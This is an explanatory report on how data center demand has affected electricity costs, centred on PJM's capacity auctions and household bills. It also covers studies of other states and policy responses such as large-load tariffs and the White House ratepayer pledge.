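PJM also hired Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast for 2027 to 2047. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead the work, presented their methods in July and August. They make one estimate by adding up individual data center projects and another from market-wide demand for data centers, adjusted for limits on how fast companies can build. They then reconcile the two and produce several scenarios. PJM plans to use the forecast to check what utilities submit, but the forecast came too late for the July auction, which used the January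 one.

PJM may not have a shortage if its forecast of data center demand is too high. The 6.8 GW shortfall in rated capacity corresponds to about 7.3 GW of peak demand. If 44% of the data center load that PJM added for 2028/29 does not appear, and nothing else changes, the capacity it has already bought will meet the requirement. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for new forecasts, but customers will still owe the $325 price for the capacity it bought in July 2026.

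## How much of a household bill in the PJM region comes from data centers?

In the first half of 2026, data centers added about $10 a month to the power bill of a PJM household using 900 kWh, if its utility or supplier passed on the full cost of capacity. That is roughly 5% of a typical bill. The $10 covers only capacity, and data centers probably raised the cost of energy and transmission too. A household's actual cost also depends on when its utility bought the power and whether the utility owns power plants.

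None of the dollar figures below are adjusted for inflation unless marked.

### Wholesale costs in the first half of 2026

The table shows the average wholesale cost of power in PJM from January to June, in dollars per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor.

| Part of the cost | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
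| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Grid services and administration | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Energy accounts for 61% of the increase and capacity for 34%. Much of the energy increase came in January, when a winter storm and high gas prices pushed the total to $191 per MWh, up from $92.97 in January 2025 (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Without January, the total for February to June rose by a third, from about $72 to $96, instead of by half.

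The capacity increase looks especially large because capacity had been unusually cheap. CAPS's *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), prepared for a group of state consumer advocates, puts the cost of capacity at $3.65 per MWh in 2024, the lowest since 2006. In 2010 it was $14.18. Consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so the 2010 cost is around $21 in today's money, slightly more than the cost in early 2026. Transmission costs have been rising for much longer, from $4.59 in 2010 to about $20.

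Some headlines presented a rise in wholesale costs as a rise in bills. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), a Bloomberg article, was about the first quarter, when the wholesale cost of power rose from $77.78 to $136.53 per MWh. Household bills did not rise nearly that much. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) described the cost correctly but attributed too much of the increase to data centers. All capacity costs, including those unrelated to data centers, made up only about a quarter of the increase.

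Bloomberg also reported that data centers had raised customers' bills by $13.8 billion through the last two capacity auctions. That money pays for capacity from June 2026 to May 2028, so none of it was in the first-quarter figures.

### From wholesale cost to monthly bill

Monitoring Analytics estimates that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026 if PJM had left data centers out of its capacity auctions. The difference is $11.11, or 9.7% of the actual cost. For a household using 900 kWh a month:

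*$11.11 per MWh ÷ 1,000 = 1.11 cents per kWh*

*1.11 cents × 900 kWh = $10.00 a month*

In Columbus, Ohio, a household using 900 kWh owed $198.53 in July, so $10 would be 5% of the bill. This is lower than 9.7% because the bill also includes local delivery.

Bills in the news are often much higher than average because of heavy use. *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an Ohio resident who was charged $281 in January. If that bill covered 1,500 kWh, data centers would account for about $17 of it, or 6%.

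The $10 estimate is probably too low for a typical home, because utilities and suppliers pay for capacity according to how much power their customers draw when demand on the grid peaks. A household using 900 kWh a month draws 1.25 kilowatts on average. Across PJM, average demand in the year to July 2026 was about 56% of the July peak, so an average customer with that use would draw about 2.25 kilowatts at the peak. A home with air conditioning might draw 3 kilowatts, which would raise its capacity cost by a third and its data center cost to about $13.

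A smaller error has the opposite effect, making the $10 figure a few percent too high. The monitor seems to divide the cost by all the power sold in PJM, including what data centers buy. Without data centers, the other customers would share the remaining capacity cost across fewer kilowatt-hours.

### Capacity prices through May 2029

The monitor's estimate for January to July is lower, at $10.48 per MWh. Together, the two estimates imply about $7.40 per MWh for July alone. At that rate, data centers added about $8 to the July bill of a household that used 1,100 kWh.

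The monthly estimate fell partly because hot weather spread the capacity cost over more kilowatt-hours. It also fell because the monitor attributes $7.3 billion of capacity costs to data centers for the capacity year that began in June, down from $9.3 billion the year before.

PJM has set capacity prices through May 2029. The table converts each auction's cost into a monthly amount for a household using 900 kWh. It spreads the cost evenly over 820 TWh, the power sold in PJM in the year to July 2026, and uses the monitor's estimates for data centers.

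| June to May | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly capacity cost | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2 | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $16 | $10 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $18 | $8 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $18 | $7 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $18 | $7 |

The biggest increase has already happened. The data center part shrinks mainly because of PJM's price limits, even though PJM expects far more data centers.

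The monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the next auction, planned for December 2026, until it removes data centers from its demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### How much of the increase came from data centers

To find how much of the $38.34 increase came from data centers, subtract what they added in early 2025 from the $11.11 they added in 2026. The $38.34 is the rise from 2025, when data centers were already raising costs, while the $11.11 is the difference between 2026 with data centers and 2026 without them. Dividing $11.11 by $38.34, which gives 29%, would therefore overstate their share of the increase.

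Customers began paying the 2025/26 capacity price in June 2025. The monitor attributes $9.3 billion of that year's capacity cost to data centers. June's share of this, spread over the first half of 2025, is about $1.90 per MWh. The monitor has no data center estimate for the previous auction, which set prices for January to May 2025. All capacity for those months cost a little over $3 per MWh on the same basis, so the data center part was at most that much.

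By this calculation, data centers' effect on capacity costs explains $6 to $9 of the $38.34 increase, or 15 to 24%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because PJM had spare capacity in 2024/25 and the price was very low. Part of this effect may overlap with the effects of plant closures and new auction rules.

### Energy and transmission costs

The monitor's estimate leaves out energy and transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted, although energy costs rose much more than capacity costs. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that there are few quantitative studies of data centers and retail rates.

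Higher fuel costs accounted for only about a third of the rise in energy prices. Monitoring Analytics found that the average real-time price rose by $20.79 per MWh between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Of that increase, $7.26 came from higher fuel costs and $9.43 from penalties for overloaded power lines.

These penalties apply when a line reaches its limit and no power plant can relieve it. PJM may then let more power flow than the limit allows, and the energy price reflects a penalty, which is $2,000 per MWh by default. Penalties on the grid's 500-kilovolt lines became almost five times as frequent, mostly because of the winter storm.

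The monitor also faults PJM, which often lowers a line's limit in its software, typically by 5%, to trigger the penalties. The monitor considers 94% of the resulting penalties incorrect. PJM told Bloomberg that prices accurately reflected supply and demand. In November, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reported that the energy market had produced competitive results over the first nine months of the year, though a competitive market can still have high prices.

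Data centers contribute to some of this congestion. On May 26, lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster in Northern Virginia, exceeded their limits for several hours. But the monitor's figures do not separate congestion caused by data centers from congestion caused by storms or PJM's own practices.

If data centers caused a tenth of the $23.47 energy increase, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay roughly $2 more a month because of them. If they caused a third, the household would pay about $7 more, which is not far below the capacity effect.

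Transmission matters less for the change over one year. Even if data centers caused the whole $1.06 increase, that would add only about $1 a month to a household bill. They may account for more of the total transmission cost, since customers are still paying for lines that utilities built for data centers in earlier years.

### New Jersey

In New Jersey, household bills hardly changed in June 2026, although wholesale costs had jumped. If utilities had passed on the full increase of $38.34 per MWh at once, a household using 650 kWh a month would have paid $25 more each month. The actual changes ranged from a cut of $3.23 to an increase of $2.23, according to NJBPU (2026), the state's utility regulator.

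The state's utilities own the wires and buy power for households at auction, earning no profit on that power. Each February they replace a third of the supply with new three-year contracts, so the power households have used since June 2026 comes from contracts signed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The regulator credited PJM's price cap with keeping the February auction results fairly flat.

Most of the increase had come a year earlier. In June 2025, the monthly bill rose from $112.25 to $134.92 at Jersey Central Power & Light and from $162.60 to $190.62 at Atlantic City Electric, the public broadcaster WHYY reported. The regulator's president blamed capacity costs, according to WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*.

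Three-year contracts did not fully protect customers that year. Jersey Central's increase of $22.67 is about 3.5 cents per kWh at 650 kWh a month. If only the newest third of the supply had become more expensive, the new contracts would have had to cost over 10 cents per kWh more than the ones they replaced. Jersey Central's new contracts cost only 11.3 cents per kWh in total in 2026, so the older contracts must also have passed on some of the higher capacity cost.

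If the full cost reached Jersey Central's customers in June 2025, data centers would account for about $7 of the $22.67, or nearly $10 if homes pay a third more than average for capacity. The rest came from other causes of higher capacity prices and from other costs.

Bill credits can temporarily hide an increase. Governor Mikie Sherrill ordered the regulator to offset the June 2026 supply increases with credits, so customers of Jersey Central and Atlantic City Electric were not supposed to see the increases. Credits don't lower the cost of the power, so the money has to come from somewhere else.

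### Pennsylvania and Illinois

The 2024 capacity auction led to a 10% increase in Philadelphia-area electricity bills that began in June 2025 and was due to phase in through the end of 2026, according to WHYY's *Regional grid operator’s ‘auction’ will result in higher electricity bills*. Households there could therefore still see their bills rise more than two years after the auction.

Two utilities gave very different estimates of what the July 2025 auction would cost their customers. PPL Electric in Pennsylvania expected an average increase of $20 a month, Bisnow reported. ComEd in Illinois expected $2 to $3.

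The estimates probably measure increases from different years. PPL's $20 is close to the whole increase since 2024/25, which is $16 a month in the table above, or about $21 for a home that pays a third more than average for capacity. ComEd's $2 to $3 fits the much smaller increase from 2025/26 to 2026/27. Neither figure is an estimate of the part due to data centers.

Households that choose their own supplier may see the cost even later. For example, a household that signed a two-year, fixed-price contract in June 2024, a month before the auction that sharply raised prices, could have kept its old rate until June 2026 and then faced two years of increases at once.

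### Virginia

Dominion's customers in Virginia are less exposed to capacity prices because the company's own power plants earn more when the auction price rises.

Passing on the full $11.11 per MWh would add $11.11 to the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kWh. If Dominion's own plants covered a hypothetical 80% of its capacity needs, and regulators credited all the extra earnings to customers, the increase would be about $2.20.

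In June 2026 the capacity price in Dominion's territory fell 26%, from $444.26 per megawatt-day to the region-wide price of $329.17, while the price in most other places rose 22%.

Energy prices matter more for Dominion's customers. The company imported 40% of its electricity in 2024. If that share was the same in 2026, the $23.47 increase in PJM's average energy cost would eventually add about $9 to a 1,000-kWh bill, mostly through the fuel charge. Data centers caused some of that increase and also gave Dominion a reason to buy more power and build more plants and lines. The monitor's estimate includes none of these effects, so it is a poor guide to what data centers cost a household in Virginia.

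### Projections for 2030 and beyond

The most widely quoted projection, from the consulting firm ICF, is that power rates in the PJM region could rise by up to 60% in five years. In August 2025, *Power costs soar in PJM region as data center demand spikes* (Kearney and McLaughlin, 2025) gave the projection as a range of 30 to 60% by 2030 for households. Lichtenberg repeated only the top of the range in July 2026, as an increase over "the next five years", although one of those years had already passed. Earlier in 2025, ICF's *Rising current* (2025) had projected increases of 15 to 40% by 2030 across US markets.

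Capacity costs alone are unlikely to raise bills by 30 to 60%, though Bisnow described that increase as a result of the capacity auction. For a household that uses 900 kWh and paid $160 a month in 2025, a 60% increase would add $96. In PJM's simulation of the 2028/29 auction without a price cap, capacity cost $29.7 billion in total, or about $33 a month for this household. That is $17 more than it paid for capacity in 2025/26, or about $22 more for a home that pays a third more than average. Most of a 60% increase would have to come from energy, transmission and local wires.

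PJM has also extended its price cap since ICF made the projection, so capacity prices cannot rise much before June 2030. This makes the top of the range less likely.

NRDC's *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns* projects an even larger increase, $70 a month for the average household. NRDC is an environmental group that wants data centers to use less power at peak times. Its projection is based on capacity costs from June 2027 to May 2033, which it charts in *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*.

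For a household using 900 kWh a month, $70 is 7.8 cents per kWh. If every customer in PJM paid that much more, the total would be about $64 billion a year, more than twice the cost of the 2028/29 auction without a cap. NRDC may have divided the region's costs among households alone. PJM serves about 67 million people, or perhaps 27 million households, and $70 a month from each would total about $23 billion a year. But businesses and data centers buy most of the power and would pay much of that cost, so the increase for an average household should be well below $70.

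## Have data centers raised rates in the rest of the country?

Outside the PJM region, no one has shown that data centers have raised household power rates in general. Between 2019 and 2025, inflation-adjusted prices fell in most of the states where electricity demand grew fastest. Some studies of data centers specifically find that they lowered household prices by a few percent, and others find an increase of about the same size. Almost all of this evidence comes from years when much of the country had spare power plants and the data center industry was far smaller than the one companies are now building.

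### How new demand can lower prices

New demand lowers the average price if supplying it costs less per kWh than the current average, and raises it if supplying it costs more. Suppose a utility sells 4 billion kWh a year at an average of 15 cents, for $600 million. A data center then starts buying another 1 billion kWh a year, a steady draw of about 114 megawatts.

If the utility can mostly use plants and lines it already has, the extra power might cost 10 cents per kWh, or $100 million:

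*$700 million ÷ 5 billion kWh = 14 cents*

If it has to build expensive new plants and lines, the extra power might cost 20 cents per kWh, or $200 million:

*$800 million ÷ 5 billion kWh = 16 cents*

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, argue that added demand has usually lowered rates, because it spreads a utility's large fixed costs over more sales and because new power plants have tended to cost less per kWh than the existing mix. Their argument assumes that companies can build new plants freely, and they warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

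Households can pay more even when the average price falls. In the 10-cent example, suppose households bought half of the original 4 billion kWh at 18 cents and businesses bought the other half at 12 cents. The average drops to 14 cents whatever the data center pays, but the household price depends on the data center's rate. The table assumes households receive all of any surplus and cover all of any shortfall.

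| Data center's rate per kWh | Effect on the utility's budget | Household price per kWh | Change in a 900-kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents | $30 million shortfall | 19.5 cents | +$13.50 |
| 10 cents | None | 18 cents | None |
| 12 cents | $20 million surplus | 17 cents | −$9.00 |

If a large new customer joins at a rate of 10 cents, the average price falls by a cent even though no existing customer pays less. A lower average price for all customers is therefore weak evidence that households have gained.

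### States with fast-growing demand

According to LBNL, average prices generally fell in real terms from 2019 to 2025 in the states where demand grew fastest, with drops of more than 1 cent per kWh in the highest-growth states. PJM was an exception.

North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska fit the pattern. Using EIA data, Pyle and Simmons found in *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?* that North Dakota's electricity sales rose 67% between 2015 and 2025 while its average price fell 6%. Consumer prices rose about 36% over that decade, so the real price fell by about 31%. New Mexico's sales rose 37%, and its price also fell. In August 2026, New Mexico's sales were 13.2% higher than a year earlier and its average price was 5.4% lower, according to EIA. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that real prices in Nebraska, where Meta has a large data center campus, were lower in 2025 than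 in 2019. Data centers account for only part of the growth in electricity sales in North Dakota and New Mexico, because both states are big oil producers and oil fields also use electricity.

Wiser and colleagues' Berkeley Lab study of 2019 to 2024 found that demand growth was associated with lower average prices in almost every version of the analysis. For household prices alone, the relationship was smaller and no longer statistically significant, the American Public Power Association reported. Businesses accounted for most of the growth in demand, and the lab noted that the usual ways of dividing costs had tended to favor large customers. Some of the fall in average prices may therefore have come from a growing share of cheap bulk sales, as in the example above.

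Pyle and Simmons found the same pattern over a longer period. They work for the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank that opposes renewable energy mandates and has received money from fossil fuel companies. The table shows their averages for five groups of ten states, with the last column adjusted for the 36% rise in consumer prices.

| Average change in electricity sales, 2015–2025 | Average price increase | After inflation |
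|---|---|---|
| −4.8% | 50.6% | +11% |
| −0.9% | 32.7% | −2% |
| +3.3% | 27.8% | −6% |
| +10.8% | 22.2% | −10% |
| +30.5% | 15.4% | −15% |

The relationship is strong, but it does not show that growth caused the lower prices. Companies that need a lot of power look for states where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap. High prices also reduce sales by encouraging people to save power or install solar panels. Sales fell most in California (9%) and Maine (7%). Solar credits have also raised other customers' rates in both states, mainly credits for rooftop panels in California and for community solar projects in Maine. State averages can also hide a price increase at one utility when prices at the others are flat.

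Pyle and Simmons also tested the effect of data centers directly, but that evidence is much less clear. In the ten states with the most data centers, prices rose by an average of 36.3% between 2015 and 2025, compared with 28.1% elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the data "firmly rejects" the idea that data centers raise prices. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 50 states, a real effect of several percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. They also counted data centers without regard to size, so a small server building counts as much as a campus that uses more power than a city.

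A comparison between states also misses any cost that data centers raise everywhere at once. For example, if they push up the price of natural gas, customers in every state pay more, and the differences between states may hardly change. Watten and colleagues estimate that power generation for data centers used about 2% of the gas consumed in the US in 2024. They think this had a small effect on the gas price because exports link American gas to a much larger world market. But they note that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 pushed US export terminals to their limits, which breaks that link and makes domestic demand matter more to the price.

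The pre-2025 relationship between demand and rates may also no longer hold. Before 2025, many utilities could serve new customers with existing plants, and equipment was cheaper. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) cites analysts who say data centers are now adding demand while everything from gas turbines to transformers costs more.

### Studies of data centers themselves

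To test whether data centers affect household power prices, Watten and colleagues used a 1947 highway plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which usually run along interstate highways, so states with more miles of planned highway later attracted more data centers. Today's power prices could not have influenced the plan. After adjusting for population and economic output, they used the planned highway miles to predict each state's data center capacity, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had higher or lower household prices.

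They estimate that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. They apply that estimate to the growth in data centers from 2019 to 2024 and calculate that this growth cut the average household's rates by 6%. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would give a cut of about 3%.

The main weakness is that the method has to compare different states in the same region, rather than each state with its own past, because the 1947 highway plan never changes. If states with long highways had cheaper power for some unrelated reason, the results would wrongly show data centers lowering prices. When Watten and colleagues followed each state over time, without using the highway plan, the effect was less than a tenth as large. They work for EPRI, which utilities largely fund, and for the climate software company Watershed.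 Their data end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices reached households.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports that data centers raised average rates by 2.7% and household rates by 2.1%. This working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology follows individual utilities from 2010 to 2024 and links the arrival of data centers to the utilities' prices and spending. At the 2025 national price, the household increase is about 0.36 cents per kWh, or $3.30 a month for a household using 900 kWh.

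Meeks and colleagues also found evidence of how data centers raise prices. Utilities invested more after data centers arrived, and regulators approved larger rate bases. Prices rose less where the new demand made better use of the existing system, which is consistent with the average-cost arithmetic. The increase was larger in states with competitive power markets and was concentrated among investor-owned utilities, where it averaged 5.6%.

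A University of Southern California study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt found that doubling the data center capacity in a utility's territory was associated with household prices only 0.62% higher, or less than $1 a month. The increase appeared mainly at rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and there was no significant effect at investor-owned utilities. Hiatt co-wrote a brief summarizing the results, *Rising Electricity Rates*, for NCEA, a think tank critical of wind and solar power.

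The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different events. Meeks and colleagues look at the arrival of data centers since 2010. Many of the places Ryu and Hiatt studied already had data centers when their data began, so part of any price increase could have come earlier. Ryu and Hiatt also caution that their retail result is an association, since prices in fast-growing areas may be rising for other reasons.

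Their wholesale results suggest a larger effect than their retail ones. Across 55 pricing zones on four large grids, including PJM's and Texas's, the wholesale price rose by an average of $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center opened. If a utility passed on the full increase, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $3 more each month. Utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts would pass on less, at least at first.

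In work described in Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng looked for local effects by comparing counties before and after a data center opened. Electricity prices rose by about 5% in the places where they could measure the effect cleanly. Those places are not typical, because most large utilities charge the same rates across many counties. A data center can then raise prices just as much in the next county, so comparing the two would show no effect. E3 called the increase small and said researchers need to do more work to estimate the effect of today's large clusters.

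Economists who studied counties with a different method also found higher electricity prices, according to Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*. The result was no longer statistically significant when they compared only counties in the same state. A Rutgers comparison of ZIP codes (2026) found that monthly bills were $2.09 higher where there was a data center, but the difference fell to $0.90 when the comparison included only places with similar bills beforehand. ZIP codes are even less suitable than counties for this comparison because utilities do not set rates by ZIP code.

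None of these studies can settle the question for 2026, because most of their data stop in 2024 or 2025 and the typical data center in them was much smaller than the new AI campuses. The estimates do suggest that, outside PJM, data centers are unlikely to have caused more than a small part of the 33% nominal increase in household electricity prices since 2019.

### Georgia's promised savings

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, expects its sales to nearly double by the early 2030s, mostly because of data centers. It has promised that revenue from large new customers will save the typical household $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031, or $306 over the three years. The savings are measured against what the bill would otherwise have been, so bills could still go up.

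So far, households have received a smaller cut that had little to do with data centers. In July 2025 Georgia's regulators froze Georgia Power's base rates for three years. The freeze excluded only fuel costs and storm damage, mostly from Hurricane Helene, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Bigger Savings for Ratepayers* (2026). In May 2026 the commission settled both, and Georgia Power says the typical household's bill fell by $4.04 a month in June.

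The reduction may not last. Inside Climate News' *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last* reports that the company agreed to cover some of its storm costs with federal tax credits for nuclear power, which it expects to have for only about two years. The credits could run out, and the rate freeze could end, shortly before the promised savings begin. By then the company may also be asking customers to pay for new power plants. If data centers use less power than the company expects, other customers could owe more for those plants than they save.

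Georgia's average price for all customers nevertheless rose 17.3% in the year to August 2026. EIA gives no cause. Georgia Power's household rates did not cause the increase, because its base rates had not changed and its fuel and storm charges had fallen. The increase must have come from business customers, from the cooperatives and city-owned utilities that serve the rest of the state, or from an error in EIA's estimate, which is based on a sample.

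Hot weather may have contributed. Georgia Power sells electricity to many large customers at prices that change hourly and rise sharply when demand is high. The increase would look bigger because August 2025 was mild. Data center demand could also have raised those hourly prices, but no published figures show by how much.

A single month is also weak evidence of the longer trend. Utility Dive reported, using LBNL's data, that Georgia had one of the country's largest declines in power bills as a share of household income between 2019 and 2025. That measure reflects rising incomes as well as power prices, so the decline does not show that data centers made power cheaper.

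### Texas and Louisiana

Electricity use in Texas has grown quickly without the price increases seen in PJM. Sales rose 32% between 2015 and 2025, and the average price has fallen in real terms since 2019. Texas has no capacity auction, so a shortage would mainly raise the price of energy. Wind and solar farms, which companies can build faster than gas plants, have helped supply keep up with demand.

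The next few years may be different. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), co-written by researchers at the federal National Laboratory of the Rockies, models what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in Texas. The projects would require 38.9 GW by 2030, nearly half of the state's peak demand in 2024.

In one representative case, the new data centers added 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, or about 1.1 cents, and transmission charges for the rest. Households would therefore pay more even if the data centers covered the full cost of their own power lines.

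The result depends heavily on where companies build power plants. With new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. If the data centers paid none of the shared transmission costs, it rose to 1.87 cents. Many announced projects will never open, so these figures estimate what a very large expansion could cost and are not a forecast.

In Louisiana, the question is whether Meta will pay for the gas plants that Entergy, a utility, is building largely for Meta's data center. Entergy is building ten, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that took part in the case. Entergy says that benefits will eventually offset the costs to other customers, but UCS considers its assumptions too optimistic. UCS also says that Entergy and Meta refused to provide information about the data center's power demand and fought a subpoena for it.

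### Are utilities shifting costs to households?

Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that this kind of secrecy lets utilities charge the public for data centers' power. They wrote the paper for Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative after reviewing nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates.

Their argument starts with the utility's incentives. Utilities profit from building infrastructure, so they want large data centers as customers. Data center companies can choose among many states, so utilities offer them low rates to compete. Households cannot choose another company to deliver their power, which makes them the easiest customers to charge for the discount.

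Large customers often negotiate individual contracts with utilities, which then ask regulators to keep the terms confidential. If a contract sets a price below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the difference in its next rate case, as in the 7-cent example above. According to S&P Global's (2025) report on the paper, regulators frequently approved such contracts in brief orders with little analysis. Regulators' staff may lack the time and money to challenge the utility's figures. Regulators may also face pressure from politicians who have already announced the project.

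A data center can also shift transmission costs to other customers without a special contract. Suppose existing lines cost $100 million a year, and the grid divides that cost according to demand in the single busiest hour. If a data center draws 200 MW in that hour and everyone else draws 800 MW, the data center owes $20 million. If it runs its backup generators and draws only 100 MW from the grid, its share falls to $11 million, and other customers owe $89 million instead of $80 million. Martin and Peskoe accept that cutting demand at the peak can also lower power prices for everyone. Over time, it can reduce the need for new lines.

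They do not estimate how much money utilities have shifted in these ways. They say outsiders can hardly check a utility's claim that data centers pay their own costs, because dividing up costs involves so much judgment. For the same reason, it is hard to prove that data centers do not pay them.

The industry mainly replies that regulators already prevent unfair charges. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Floodlight that state commissions have the authority and expertise to divide costs fairly (*Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*). Chris Crosby, head of the developer Compass Datacenters, wrote in Utility Dive that the utilities he deals with take great care to charge large customers for the capacity they need. He said Compass had spent $52.5 million on a substation and nearly $20 million to secure land for transmission lines in north Texas. He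 blamed speculators who request power for projects they may never build, and agreed that other customers can end up paying when those projects fail.

E3's review of 11 studies is the most detailed reply. The Data Center Coalition paid for the review and read it before publication. The review found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. One of the 11 studies was E3's own work for the Virginia legislature's research commission, which found no cost shift to households in the state with the most data centers. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. At a utility with a million customers, the surplus from one site would be worth $3.40 a year to each customer.

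These findings weaken the claim that households have already been paying large hidden subsidies. But E3 tested whether data centers cover the costs that utilities assign to them, which leaves out what other customers pay when data centers raise the market price of power. E3 also acknowledges that few quantitative studies exist, that many of them show only correlation, and that the risk of cost shifting grows as demand rises faster. For example, if a commission divides the cost of a new power line using demand figures from before a data center opened, households will pay too much of it until the commission updates the figures.

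## Can data centers be made to pay their own costs?

State regulators can make data centers pay for most of the plants and power lines that a utility builds for them, and several states have started to. But no rule in force in December 2026 makes data centers cover the extra amount everyone else pays when data center demand raises PJM's capacity price. PJM asked federal regulators to approve two plans for handling data centers. The regulators rejected most of one and suspended the other, so the auction for new power supplies, planned for September 2026, did not take place.

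### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very big customers. It protects other customers if a utility builds for a data center that then uses less power than planned, leaves early or never opens. The data center signs a long contract and pays a minimum amount each month, however little power it uses. Many tariffs also require collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, and an exit fee for leaving before the contract ends.

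In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a rate class for Dominion customers with demand of at least 25 MW. It takes effect in January 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW but uses only 30 MW. The table applies round monthly charges of $5 per kilowatt for wires and $10 for generation, not Dominion's actual rates.

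| Monthly charge | For the full 100 MW | For the 30 MW used | Minimum in the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | $500,000 | $150,000 | $425,000 |
| Generation | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $450,000 | $1,025,000 |

If Dominion had built everything for 100 MW and charged the data center only for what it used, other customers could have been left paying $1.05 million a month. The minimum payments reduce that to $475,000. The lower minimum for generation makes some sense, because Dominion can use a spare power plant to serve other customers but may have no other use for a substation beside an empty data center.

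The contract is also much shorter than the life of the equipment. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines that last 40 years, the lines still have a book value of $650 million after 14 years. If the data center then leaves and no one replaces it, other customers could owe that amount plus the utility's return.

Large-load tariffs can also discourage speculative projects. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved one that requires new data centers to pay AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of data centers seeking power then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Shorter lists should make PJM's demand forecasts more realistic, which can lower capacity prices.

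But a tariff cannot stop a regional capacity price from rising, because it divides one utility's costs among that utility's customers, while PJM sets the capacity price from demand across its whole region. In the earlier example of a grid that needs 100 GW, 3 GW of new data centers raised the yearly cost of capacity from $3.2 billion to $9.7 billion. If the data centers pay their full share in proportion to their demand, they pay about $0.3 billion. Everyone else pays $9.4 billion, which is $6.2 billion more than before.

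Tariffs protect households better where a vertically integrated utility supplies most of its own power, because most of the cost of serving a data center then goes through the rate case.

### State laws

Some legislatures have written similar terms into law. Oregon's POWER Act of June 2025 requires regulators to put data centers above 20 MW in their own rate class, with contracts of at least 10 years. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed the same month, requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and to disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their use in a grid emergency. The law also required regulators to review how they divide transmission costs.

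A state in PJM cannot set the wholesale price of power, because FERC regulates it, but it can add supply. New Jersey law requires 1,000 MW of energy storage, and the state recently awarded 355 MW to three projects. According to FERC commissioner David Rosner, state staff expect those projects to save customers more than $169 million by increasing competition in the capacity market.

### The White House pledge

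On March 4, 2026, executives from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that their data centers "will not increase household electricity costs for American citizens". They promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them. They will also "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the power.

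The last promise resembles the minimum payment in a large-load tariff. It becomes enforceable only when a company signs a contract or a state commission approves a rate. The proclamation makes the pledge national policy but includes no penalty or method for checking whether a data center has raised household costs. The administration chose industry commitments over new legal mandates, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*.

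Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that in July Trump was preparing to announce almost 200 more signers. They included utilities, whose participation could matter because they propose the rates that data centers pay. But the utilities' public statements were vaguer than the companies' promise in March. American Electric Power said it would manage growth in demand "while helping keep energy affordable", according to the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026).

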